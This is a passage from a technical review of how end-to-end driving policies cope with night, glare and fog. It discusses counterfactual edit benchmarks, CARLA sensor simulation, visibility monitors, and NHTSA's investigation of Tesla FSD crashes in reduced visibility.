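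A simulator can do better because it can move the sun and add lamps. *LANTERN* (2026), a benchmark built in CARLA, puts the sun 20 degrees below the horizon for a clear night and 15 degrees below for a rainy one. But game engines don't simulate photon counts, so their night images are usually free of noise unless the tester adds it. Driving tests may also leave out night scenes even when night data exist. *LANTERN* has 300 night sequences in an 859-sequence extension of its recorded data, but its closed-loop tests go no darker than dusk.

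The best comparison would use photographs of one road taken by day and by night from the same spot. *DarkDriving* (2026) provides such pairs, taken on a closed test field with camera positions matched to within centimetres, and uses them to study image enhancement and object detection. Nobody seems to have run a driving policy on them yet, though doing so would take fairly few resources.

### Low sun, headlights and tunnel exits

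Bright light can damage an image in two ways. Where the sun or a lamp falls on the sensor, the pixels saturate and that part of the scene is lost. Light also bounces between the lens surfaces and lands elsewhere in the image, and its source may even be slightly outside the frame. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), written for spacecraft cameras, calls the discrete shapes this produces "flares" and the diffuse spread "glare". The pattern depends on the lens, so a flare rendered from a standard template may look nothing like the one a given car will record.

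Diffuse glare, like fog, adds light that carries no information about the road. Suppose each sensor cell collects 1,000 photons from the background and 100 more or fewer from a pedestrian, a difference of about three times the noise. If glare adds 9,000 photons to every cell, the difference is still 100, but the noise rises from about 32 to 100. Software can subtract the average glare but not its noise. Unlike fog, glare doesn't get worse with distance, so it can hide a pedestrian 8 metres away as completely as a car 80 metres away.

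A camera that has adjusted to a dark tunnel overexposes the road outside, so the exit appears as a white patch in which a stopped car is invisible, even in perfect weather. If the exposure takes half a second to readjust, a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 12.5 metres in that time. Tests on single, well-exposed images will miss this problem.

Glare can also cause false detections. In *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026), severe glare added phantom obstacles to the map a robot built from depth measurements. The share of runs it completed fell from 100% to 28.6%, and its emergency stops rose from 0.12 to 6.84 per ten metres. Discounting unreliable depth readings brought completion back to 91.4%. The robot was not running an end-to-end driving policy, but braking for phantom obstacles would also be a problem for a car in fast traffic.

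### The edits in *Beyond the Leaderboard*

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of a lighting change with the effect of removing a pedestrian. It gave each policy three versions of real recorded frames with a pedestrian close to the car's path: the original, one without the pedestrian, and one with night-style lighting.

To remove the pedestrian, they projected the annotated 3D box into the image, used a segmentation network to outline the person within it, and used a second network to fill the hole with plausible background. For the one policy that used lidar, they also deleted the lidar points inside the box. An independent object detector found the pedestrian in every original frame and in 8.5% of the edited frames.

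The night-style edit applies a formula to every image the policy uses. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it reduces colour saturation to 45%, raises the values to the power 2.2, multiplies them by 0.45, and adds a blue tint and random noise of 7 grey levels. Leaving the tint aside, asphalt at level 102 out of 255 falls to about 15 and a dark coat at level 51 falls to about 3, so the difference between them shrinks from 51 levels to 12, compared with noise of 7. The detector still found 89.9% of the pedestrians.

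Yang and colleagues then measured the average distance between two plans over 2.5 seconds, sampled every tenth of a second. Call the original plan X_O, the plan without the pedestrian X_R and the night-style plan X_N. Their "causal faithfulness ratio" is

CFR = mean distance(X_O, X_R) / mean distance(X_O, X_N)

Lighting affected the plan more than the pedestrian did for all six policies. They scored between 0.23 and 0.47, and every 95% interval was below one. A score above one would mean that the pedestrian mattered more.

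Three of the policies, LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2, are planners trained on recorded driving from NAVSIM, a planning benchmark. The other three, SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, are VLAs. SimLingo was trained in CARLA, and Alpamayo 1.5 is the successor to Alpamayo-R1. The table gives each policy's ratio, which is its planned distance divided by the human driver's, and shows how the night-style edit changed its speed and its average distance from the pedestrian.

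| Policy | Planned distance (human = 1) | CFR | Speed change | Clearance change (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | +37% | −0.37 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | +12% | −0.24 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | −8% | +0.15 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | +16% | −0.47 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | −0.3% | +0.005 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | −2% | +0.03 |

A low ratio could mean that the pedestrian required no reaction, so the researchers also looked for cases that did require one. They ran each policy on 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore, at the recorded speed and with the speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second. In 787 of the 4,428 combinations of policy, scene and speed, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. In 15 of those 787 (1.9%), including the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and increased the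 clearance by at least half a metre.

This number is damning, though the set-up may make it look somewhat worse than it is. The recorded car was standing still in most of these scenes, so a policy that sees several past frames, as AutoVLA does, gets images from a stationary car alongside a conflicting speed reading of 8 metres per second. A 2.5-second plan also leaves out anything the car would do later. But at the recorded speed, where the images and speed reading agree, the count was one in 53.

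The policies had low collision rates mainly when their plans went nowhere near the pedestrian. With the speed input set to 8 metres per second, DiffusionDrive's plans collided in 7.6% of cases when the pedestrian was visible and 9.2% when the pedestrian was removed. SimLingo, which planned to travel more than twice the human's distance, collided in 40.5% and 36.6% of cases, respectively. SimLingo was trained only on simulated images from CARLA, so its result also reflects the switch to real camera images.

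### Should a driver ignore the lighting?

Darkness can require a driver to slow down. Suppose dipped headlights reveal a pedestrian in dark clothes at 40 metres. With the one-second reaction time and the braking assumed for fog, a car can stop in that distance from about 60 km/h, so a careful driver going faster than that slows down. Yang and colleagues treat the night-style edit as irrelevant, writing that "Lighting should not change what a driver does", but this is wrong as a general rule.

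The ratio penalises a policy for slowing down in the dark. Gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared shortens a 2.5-second plan by about 3 metres and moves it by about 1 metre on average. A policy that braked this way in the dark, and moved its plan by half a metre for a pedestrian, would get a ratio of 0.5 and fail, while a policy that ignored darkness completely would pass easily.

Crash records also suggest caution about darkness. In *Preliminary Analysis of Construction Work Zone on Roadways in Florida* (2025), lit roads at night accounted for 22% of work-zone crashes and 53% of deaths, while daylight accounted for 66% of crashes and 22% of deaths. Lit roads at night therefore had about seven times as many deaths per crash as roads in daylight, although night traffic also differs in speed and in how many drivers are tired or drunk.

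The premise is more defensible for the frames in this study. At 8 metres per second a car stops in about 13 metres, well within the range of its headlights, and the pedestrian is still visible in nine out of ten edited images, so there is little reason to slow much and none to speed up. The last two columns of the table are therefore more informative than the ratio. DiffusionDrive and SimLingo have the same ratio as LTF, 0.23, and all three respond in the wrong direction. Alpamayo 1.5 has nearly the same ratio, but its speed and clearance hardly change overall, so its plans must shift in ways that mostly cancel out. DiffusionDriveV2 slows down and keeps further away, which is roughly the desired response.

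A change in the wrong direction isn't always immediately dangerous. If DiffusionDrive's planned distance grows in proportion to its speed, the plan still covers only about 70% of the human's distance. The clearance figure is also an average over the whole plan, so driving faster towards someone ahead lowers it even if the steering doesn't change. But DiffusionDrive's good safety record on these frames depends on its short plans, and a change of lighting lengthens them.

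It is unclear why a darker picture would make a policy speed up. The policy may have lost some cue for caution, or it may have learned from human drivers who go faster on emptier roads at night. The small imitation model also drove faster in CARLA's fog.

### What the editing itself could contribute

The removal edit leaves traces, and a policy might react to those instead of the missing person. The researchers measured this by pasting filled-in patches onto empty road, which moved the plans 5–17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. Such traces would normally make the pedestrian look more influential than it is, so correcting for them would lower the ratio. Failed removals would make the pedestrian look less influential. If the 8.5% of pedestrians that the detector could still find had no effect at all, correcting for them would raise the highest ratio from 0.47 to about 0.51. When the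 researchers kept only edits that the detector had confirmed, the ratios were 0.30–0.64, still below one.

The night-style edit is the weaker half of the comparison because it has no such control. It changes every pixel in every camera, while the removal changes one small patch in one camera. It also leaves a daytime sky as the brightest part of the scene, keeps the sun's shadows, and turns on no lamps, so the policies may be reacting more to an unnatural image than to darkness. Noise could also explain part of the effect, since noise of 10 grey levels alone moved nearly a fifth of Alpamayo R1's plans in *Lost in Fog*. Testing the noise, tint and darkening separately, with the same frames and code, would show how much each contributes.

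The ratio also depends on the strength of the edit. A milder night would raise every policy's score, and there is no natural way to equate one pedestrian with a given amount of darkness. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* instead removes the object identified as important in the model's reasoning, and compares the resulting change in the plan with the change from blanking the cameras. This scale at least has a fixed end, since no image can contain less than a blank one. As an example of how much blanking can affect a planner, *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that it raised one planner's mean error from 0.59 to 2.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%.

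### From Boston to Singapore

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a diagnosis made in one city holds in another. They made seven predictions from 88 frames from Boston, where traffic keeps right, before computing anything on 148 frames from Singapore, where it keeps left. The test covers five policies and excludes Alpamayo 1.5, which came out too late for its results to count as predicted.

Four predictions held. The night-style edit again changed every policy's plan more than the pedestrian did. The policies ranked in nearly the same order by planned distance, with a rank correlation of 0.90. SimLingo again collided most often, at almost the same rate with and without the pedestrian. The fourth prediction was about steadiness, which is how little a plan changes when a pedestrian who required no reaction is removed. The steadiness ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the earlier one,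 exactly the threshold set in advance. A random ordering of five policies would reach 0.60 about one time in six, but the prediction also required SimLingo to rank last, which it did.

Three predictions failed. The researchers expected at least 70% of the individual values to stay within their Boston intervals, but 60% did. They also expected the safety gained from seeing a pedestrian to stay clearly below 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. The estimates for DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 were 0.09 and 0.11, but their upper limits exceeded 0.15. The worst failure was the prediction that policies would change less between cities if darkness and pedestrians shifted their plans in unrelated directions. The correlation was −0.90, the opposite of what the researchers expected, and they have dropped the measure.

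A few dozen frames can show which policy plans furthest or is most easily disturbed, but the exact numbers don't carry over from one city to the other. The lighting result settled within 14 frames, while determining whether a policy responds to danger at all took between 57 and 1,326, depending on the policy. The test applied the same artificial night to both cities, so it doesn't show whether the lighting result would hold on a real night.

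The lighting ratio was also a poor guide to safety. All six policies were ranked by how often they kept at least 1.5 seconds away from a pedestrian in the Singapore NAVSIM scenes. The ratio measured in Boston had a correlation of −0.37 with that ranking, so if anything the policies with better ratios did worse. Steadiness did much better, at 0.83, but the collision rate on unedited frames did nearly as well, at 0.81. These figures are rough because they come from only six policies, but they suggest that the edits are more useful for explaining a policy's behaviour than for choosing between policies.

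### Other tests of planning and driving

Motion blur may deserve more attention than darkness. In *RoCA* (2025), the SparseDrive-S planner had a mean path error of 0.58 metres and a collision rate of 0.145% under synthetic low light, compared with 0.73 metres and 0.369% under synthetic blur. Retraining on the degraded images cut the collision rate under blur to 0.118% but raised it under low light to 0.228%, even though the path error fell. A long exposure at night combines low light with blur, but a test that darkens sharp daytime frames includes only low light, which was the milder problem before retraining.

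*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to redraw recorded scenes in ten styles, including dawn, dusk and dappled light but not night. Averaged over five styles the planners had never seen, planning scores fell by 10.1% for LTF, 7.9% for DiffusionDrive and 5.8% for GTRS-Dense. The average includes changes other than lighting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dusk. In these styles, LTF left the drivable area more often, while GTRS-Dense mostly made less progress along the road.

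That study replaced each planner's image network with DINOv3, a large network trained on general images, and kept its weights fixed. The drops shrank to 1.0% or less. Fine-tuning a smaller version of DINOv3 on the driving data raised the drop from 2.2% to 7.5%, so the protection seems to come from preserving the features learned from general images.

Closed-loop results at night are less consistent. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) reports a performance drop of about 31% from day to night. *DecoupleGS* (2026) includes night and blinding glare in its hardest level, but its levels also differ in traffic, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of lighting.

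*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tests driving policies on 100 difficult CARLA scenarios with work zones and pedestrians. SimLingo, which uses only cameras, hit fixed parts of the scene on 6 of 34 routes on a clear day and 16 of 33 on a stormy night. LEAD, which adds lidar and radar, hit them on 9 of 34 and 7 of 33. The researchers conclude that lidar and radar may be necessary in poor visibility. But the route counts for each policy add up to 100 across all weather conditions, so each route apparently ran in only one of them, and the night routes may have been harder for SimLingo for reasons other than the weather. In *WZPlanner*, the same group ran identical work-zone scenarios in each weather condition, and SimLingo's driving score fell by only about two points on the stormy night.

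In one *Safe2Drive* case, a child ran across the road on a stormy night, and SimLingo hit the child at 35.9 km/h, 0.65 seconds after the child became visible. At that speed, a car travels about 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds and needs more than 8 metres to stop, even if it brakes instantly. No policy could have avoided the collision by braking alone at that point, but a slower approach could have prevented it. LEAD drove more slowly and had 1.2 seconds to react, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h.

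Guo and colleagues tested an older camera policy in CARLA at night with glare, where it completed 55.1% of routes in one town and 50.8% in another. Adding a simulated heat image raised these figures to 94.2% and 91.5%. CARLA has no infrared camera, so they derived the heat image from the simulator's object labels, which a real car would not have. The gain therefore shows how well the policy can drive when its input already marks the pedestrians, and a real infrared camera would probably help less.

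The most direct evidence on glare comes from a real car. For *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, researchers in Munich altered the live camera images of a Volkswagen Passat while a small steering network modelled on DAVE-2 drove it at 20 km/h along a street without lane markings. Each alteration had five levels of strength. The researchers started at level 5, the strongest, and went down one level after every failure. Brightening the whole image caused no failure even at level 5, while darkening it caused one at that level only. Artificial sun glare caused failures at levels 5, 4 and 3, when the car turned too little in the bends about halfway along the route.

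This fits the distinction between changing an image's tone and losing information from it, because glare hides part of the road and brightening mostly doesn't. However, the levels of different alterations aren't comparable, and the speed was fixed, so the policy couldn't slow down. Errors on recorded images would have predicted this order, but they were unreliable elsewhere in the study. For example, JPEG compression affected steering on recorded images less than darkening did, yet it made the car fail at three levels.

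The researchers then retrained the network on altered images and drove the full street in natural conditions, with three runs for each. They report that the retrained network drove better than before in real sun glare and rain, and equally well in normal conditions.

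## Detecting that the camera cannot see well enough

Driving well with a poor image and detecting that the image is too poor are separate abilities. A policy that copes with thin haze may be unable to detect when the haze has become too thick. Another may drive badly in any fog but detect it early and slow down, which could make it the safer of the two. Most of the tests described so far measured only how well the policy drove.

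Degradation detection recognises when camera input is too poor and then warns the driver or limits the system. A runtime monitor is a program that does this while the car is driving. It can measure the image directly, for example by the share of saturated pixels or the contrast of lane lines at known distances, or it can use a network trained on labelled examples of fog and glare. Either way, it produces a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The monitor could also look for instability in the driving policy itself, such as the changed explanations in *Lost in Fog*.

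The monitor has to estimate how far away the camera could detect a car if there were one. The policy's list of detected objects is not enough for this, because the list is empty both when the road is empty and when fog hides the only car on it.

### The conditions a system is designed for

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including road types, speeds, light and weather. A monitor can enforce a visibility limit only if the limit is defined in terms the car can measure. Tesla's guide for emergency services lists "moderate rain, fog, or snow" among the operating conditions of its Cybercab robotaxi, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. "Moderate" does not specify a visibility in metres. The limit should also depend on speed. By the earlier calculation, a car in fog with 100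 metres of visibility can stop in time from about 69 km/h, so that fog could be within the domain at 50 km/h and outside it at 90 km/h.

A driverless car has to respond by itself when conditions exceed the limit. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system, so a person has to watch the road and take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, also holds that person responsible for deciding whether conditions suit the system. In a 2024 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01*, NHTSA suggested that drivers in four crashes may not have known this.

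### How much warning a driver needs

Takeover time is the time between an alert and the driver's first effective action. The driver has to notice the alert, look at the road, work out what is wrong and move a hand or foot. Someone who is already watching the road generally does this faster than someone looking at a phone.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, the driver takes T seconds to respond, and the brakes then slow the car at a rate a. To stop in time, the driver needs the alert at least

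T + v/(2a)

seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with braking at 6 metres per second squared, the second term is 2.1 seconds. A driver who takes 3 seconds to respond therefore needs 5.1 seconds of warning, or 127 metres. The table shows what happens with less, for assumed takeover times of 1.5 and 3 seconds.

| Warning before the obstacle | Distance left | Impact speed, 1.5 s takeover | Impact speed, 3 s takeover |
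|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 50 m | 78 km/h | 90 km/h |
| 3 s | 75 m | 48 km/h | 90 km/h |
| 4 s | 100 m | Stops in time | 65 km/h |
| 5 s | 125 m | Stops in time | 18 km/h |
| 6 s | 150 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |

With two seconds of warning, the slower driver hits the obstacle before touching the brake.

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the obstacle is practically invisible at 127 metres. A monitor that reacts only when the policy has trouble with a particular object will therefore react too late for the slower driver. It has to respond to the fog itself, before the obstacle becomes visible.

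The car can also shorten its stopping distance by slowing down as soon as it raises the alarm. If it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared during the 3-second takeover, it covers 66 metres instead of 75 and slows to 19 metres per second. Full braking then takes another 30 metres, so the total falls from 127 metres to 96.

Stopping in a traffic lane creates a different danger. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it isn't clear whether visibility was a factor.

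These calculations also assume that the driver is awake. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked patrol car at a closed-off crash scene in California, and the driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was active. The article also describes automation complacency, people's tendency to become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving smoothly.

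### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

When Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system through a software update to existing and new cars.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. NHTSA's letter to Tesla that November limited "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside that definition, because the car has wipers and headlights.

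On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The upgrade could be the basis for a recall, according to a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. The number of crashes had risen to nine, and NHTSA planned to examine six more that might be related.

The alleged defect had also become more specific. In 2024 it was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new stage, describes it as a failure to detect that the cameras are impaired and to warn the driver. The investigation now focuses more on that detection than on how FSD drives with impaired cameras.

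NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, adds that Tesla's answers revealed further crashes with missing or late alerts. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. That finding seems to apply only to the further crashes, not to all nine, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA says the evidence raises concerns but hasn't yet concluded that the cars have a defect.

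Press reports agree on one fatal crash but differ on the injuries. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports two other crashes with injuries. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site Electrek, reports one. NHTSA's own table lists one death, one injured person and two "injury incidents". Two non-fatal injury crashes would injure at least two people, so these figures are consistent only if one of the two incidents is the fatal crash. The table therefore probably means one person killed and one injured, the same casualties as in October 2024. However, NHTSA doesn't explain the entry, and its 2024 table did not count the fatal crash as an injury incident.

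Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. NHTSA is concerned about the updated detector as well as the original. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

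Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this means that the network uses raw sensor values, it could avoid losing detail in tone mapping. But it could not recover detail lost to saturation or glare noise, and it would do little about dust or fog between the car and an obstacle.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how far the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla had concluded.

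NHTSA also asks why Tesla in 2024 changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and what testing Tesla had done. A silent alert could easily lengthen takeover time for anyone who isn't looking at the screen. The agency asks whether 15 public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which gives drivers who believe it less reason to watch for fog.

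Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those for details of each crash and for the "Radar Saves Us" material. The deadline for data on mileage, warning intervals and the detector's error counts stayed in August. No recall, decision to close the case or substantive reply from Tesla seems to have become public by early December 2026. Digital Trends still described the investigation as current in October.

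Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to early-access users on 21 November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the company's claims, which include "25x better handling of safety critical cases" and improved speed handling in bad weather. The release notes describe the first claim as a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, but Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* points out that Tesla gives no baseline. An intervention rate is also a poor measure of whether the system detects that it cannot see well enough, because if both the system and the driver miss the fog, the car can crash without an intervention.

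The release notes list no change to degradation detection. According to the notes, driver monitoring is now less strict in the higher-speed profiles, where the car travels farthest during a takeover.

### What the crashes can establish

The crashes are good evidence that the failure happens on real roads in customers' cars, but they don't show how often. Nine crashes would be alarming over a million miles of fog, dust and glare, but might compare well with human drivers over a billion. The figure of 3.2 million vehicles doesn't help, because it doesn't measure how far they drove with FSD engaged or in what weather.

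NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model since July 2024. This would show how much people use FSD, but not how much they use it in poor visibility. Finding that out would require matching trips with weather and sun position, or running a reliable visibility detector over the fleet's recordings. Using Tesla's existing detector would be circular, because the count would omit the miles in which it failed to detect poor visibility.

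The count of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The 2024 letter counted a crash as relevant if FSD was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it, and the 2026 letter reduced this to 15 seconds. Because the investigation collects crashes, it leaves out cases where an alert came early enough and no crash occurred.

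Outsiders also cannot tell which part of the system failed. The image may have contained no trace of the vehicle ahead, or the network may have missed a trace that was there. The detector may have scored the image as acceptable, or it may have detected the poor visibility but alerted the driver too late. The driver may also have received an alert and not acted on it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires the camera images, the detector's scores and the times of the alerts, all from the same crash. NHTSA has requested video, vehicle logs, the planned path and the interval between the last visibility alert and the crash.

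### Testing a runtime monitor

The basic test runs the monitor on images already labelled as degraded or acceptable. The missed-detection rate is the share of degraded images that raise no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable images that raise one. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the four counts behind these rates (true and false positives and negatives) for two Tesla functions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and for the functions' thresholds.

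A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still raise many false alarms, because visibility is usually good. Suppose that 1% of driving minutes are degraded, and that a monitor detects 95% of those but also raises an alarm in 2% of the acceptable ones. Over 10,000 minutes, it raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. About two thirds of its alarms are false, and at more than one false alarm an hour, many drivers would learn to ignore it.

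Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more real fog. Both rates must be measured at the same threshold, or a company could report a low miss rate at one setting and a low false-alarm rate at another. NHTSA asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility also changed the rate of missed detections.

The labels should record whether the system could still detect a car at its stopping distance, rather than whether the scene is foggy, because the danger of fog depends on speed. In a simulator, the tester can check this by placing a car at that distance. The monitor should give the same warning on an identical run without the car, since it has to recognise poor visibility before an obstacle appears. Pale scenes with good visibility, such as a snowy road under an overcast sky, help testers find false alarms.

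Frame-by-frame accuracy can hide a late warning. If a car spends 60 seconds in a fog bank and the monitor detects the fog after five, the monitor is right on 92% of the frames, but at 90 km/h the car has travelled 125 metres before the warning. A test should therefore treat each fog bank as one event and count a detection as successful only if it leaves the driver enough time to take over and stop.

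NHTSA's letter divides the delay into intervals that a tester could also use: from when the obscurity comes into view to when the system detects it, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. A long first interval suggests a problem with the detector, while a slow alert after quick detection is more likely due to the logic that triggers alerts. An average over all events would again be misleading, because a few very late alerts can cause most of the crashes. The number of events also matters, because a monitor that catches 30 out of 30 fog banks could still have a true miss rate of about 10%.

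None of these measurements includes the driver's response. Measuring takeover time requires tests with human drivers, ideally after they have used the system long enough to stop watching the road closely, and with the car's actual alert colour and sound.

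## Colour images, depth, segmentation and lidar as inputs

A monitor that recognises fog can slow the car, but it can't restore the information that the fog has removed. It may help to give the policy something other than a colour image, such as a map of distances, a map of object classes or laser measurements. In a simulator, policies with these inputs can seem almost unaffected by fog. Whether a real car would do as well depends on where the simulator gets the data.

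### What each simulated sensor returns

CARLA's colour (RGB) camera renders the appearance of the scene, including fog, shadows and reflections. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, by default it also adds grain, lens flare and a glow around bright lights, and adjusts exposure automatically. With these defaults, the exposure adapts three times as fast to a brighter scene as to a darker one.

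The depth camera is one of the two pseudo-sensors introduced earlier. CARLA reads its distances from the depth buffer, which the graphics engine uses to work out which surface is in front. It stores the distance d, in metres, in the three colour channels of an image:

d = 1000 × (R + 256·G + 256²·B) / (256³ − 1)

This covers a kilometre in steps of 0.06 millimetres, far finer than any car's sensor could measure on a street.

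The segmentation camera, the other pseudo-sensor, labels each pixel by looking up the tags of the object shown there, not by recognising the object. CARLA's *python api* describes these tags as attached to each object's template. A traffic light, for example, has the tags "Pole" and "TrafficLight".

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. CARLA traces a straight ray for each pulse and returns the 3D point where the ray first hits something, along with an intensity.

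CARLA generates the depth, segmentation and lidar outputs from the geometry of the virtual town. Its weather settings, which include the height of the sun, affect only the colour camera, so darkness and glare don't affect the other sensors.

### One pedestrian in fog

Suppose a pedestrian stands 50 metres ahead in fog with a visibility of 100 metres, wearing a coat that would look 50 grey levels darker than the background in clear air. The table shows what each sensor would return if the tester has matched CARLA's fog to that visibility.

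| Input | Clear air | Fog in CARLA | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 50 levels of contrast | 7 levels | 7 levels |
| Depth | 50 m | 50 m | An estimate from the faded image |
| Segmentation | "Pedestrian" | "Pedestrian" | An estimate from the faded image |
| Lidar signal, relative to clear air | 100% | 100% | About 2%, plus false points from droplets |

The lidar signal falls further than the image contrast because the pulse crosses the fog twice. The 2% figure assumes that fog weakens the laser about as much as visible light. A real lidar might still detect the pedestrian, because it times the returning pulse and doesn't need contrast against the haze.

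CARLA's depth and class labels do not change with the weather, so a policy that drives from them receives the same input for a pedestrian in fog as in sunshine. The set-up therefore guarantees that the policy drives equally well in both. Used this way, the depth and labels are privileged input, like the object labels from which Guo and colleagues made their heat image.

Perfect depth and labels are still useful in testing because they show how well the planning part would drive if perception never failed. If a policy hits a pedestrian even with perfect labels, better fog handling won't prevent the collision.

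### How simulated lidar treats weather

CARLA's lidar does include a model of the air. In the formula that CARLA's *release 0.9.10* (2020) introduced, a point at distance d has the relative intensity

I = exp(−a·d)

where a is an attenuation rate. CARLA's source code makes this rate a property of the lidar itself, with a default of 0.004 per metre, so raising the fog density leaves it unchanged. The weather settings in the newer CARLA version for Unreal Engine 5 include dust storms as well as fog, but no lidar attenuation.

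At the default rate, the pedestrian's points have an intensity of 82%. The lidar discards 45% of all points at random to imitate ordinary losses. It discards more only where the intensity is below 80%, beyond about 56 metres.

The spacing between the points matters much more than these losses. The *Sensors reference* lists a default range of 10 metres, so the tester has to raise it for the lidar to reach the pedestrian. With 32 lasers, 56,000 points a second and ten rotations a second, neighbouring points at 50 metres are about 1.8 metres apart horizontally and 1.1 metres vertically. At that distance, the lidar records roughly one point every four rotations on a pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall, with or without fog.

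A tester can approximate fog by changing the lidar settings separately. CARLA's formula uses the one-way distance, so the attenuation rate has to be twice the scattering coefficient, or about 0.078 per metre for a visibility of 100 metres. This gives the pedestrian's points the correct intensity of 2%. But with the other settings at their defaults, the lidar would discard only about 39% of these points, in addition to the random losses, while a real sensor with a noise floor might lose all of them.

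None of these settings adds false points. Fog droplets cause them by reflecting some of the pulse straight back, as Hahner and colleagues (2021) describe in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, where they add simulated fog to real lidar recordings. *Quantifying automotive lidar system uncertainty in adverse weather* (2025) implements lidar models for fog, rain, snow, dust and smog in CARLA and compares the results with real experiments, so researchers who want fog to affect both sensors have a suitable tool.

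Other simulators differ in whether weather affects lidar. The documentation of the driving simulator monoDrive states that weather attenuates its lidar data. In *Fog and Volumetrics Do Not Affect LiDAR Sensor*, a user of NVIDIA's robot simulator Isaac Sim reports that, as in CARLA, dense fog appears in the camera image but does not change the lidar points. Anyone reading a fog result for a policy that uses lidar therefore has to check whether the fog affected the lidar. If it didn't, the test shows how the policy drives with degraded camera images and lidar data unaffected by fog.

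### The case for depth and labels, and the objection

An intermediate representation is a description of the scene, such as a depth map or a map of object classes, that a system computes from its sensors before it plans. The argument for using one is that it discards visual details that don't matter for driving. Asphalt can be dark, pale, wet or badly rendered, but a class map always labels it "road". A policy trained on class maps never learns to depend on the asphalt's colour, so a new colour can't affect it.

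Researchers first used segmentation as an input to move driving policies from simulation to the real world. *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) put a segmentation network between the camera and the driving policy. The policy was trained in simulation and then drove a one-fifth-scale robotic truck without further training. *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun, 2019) found that agents given representations such as depth and segmentation learned faster and coped better with unfamiliar environments, including in simulated city driving. Its main comparison used perfect representations from the simulator, so it measured how much perception helps when it makes no errors.

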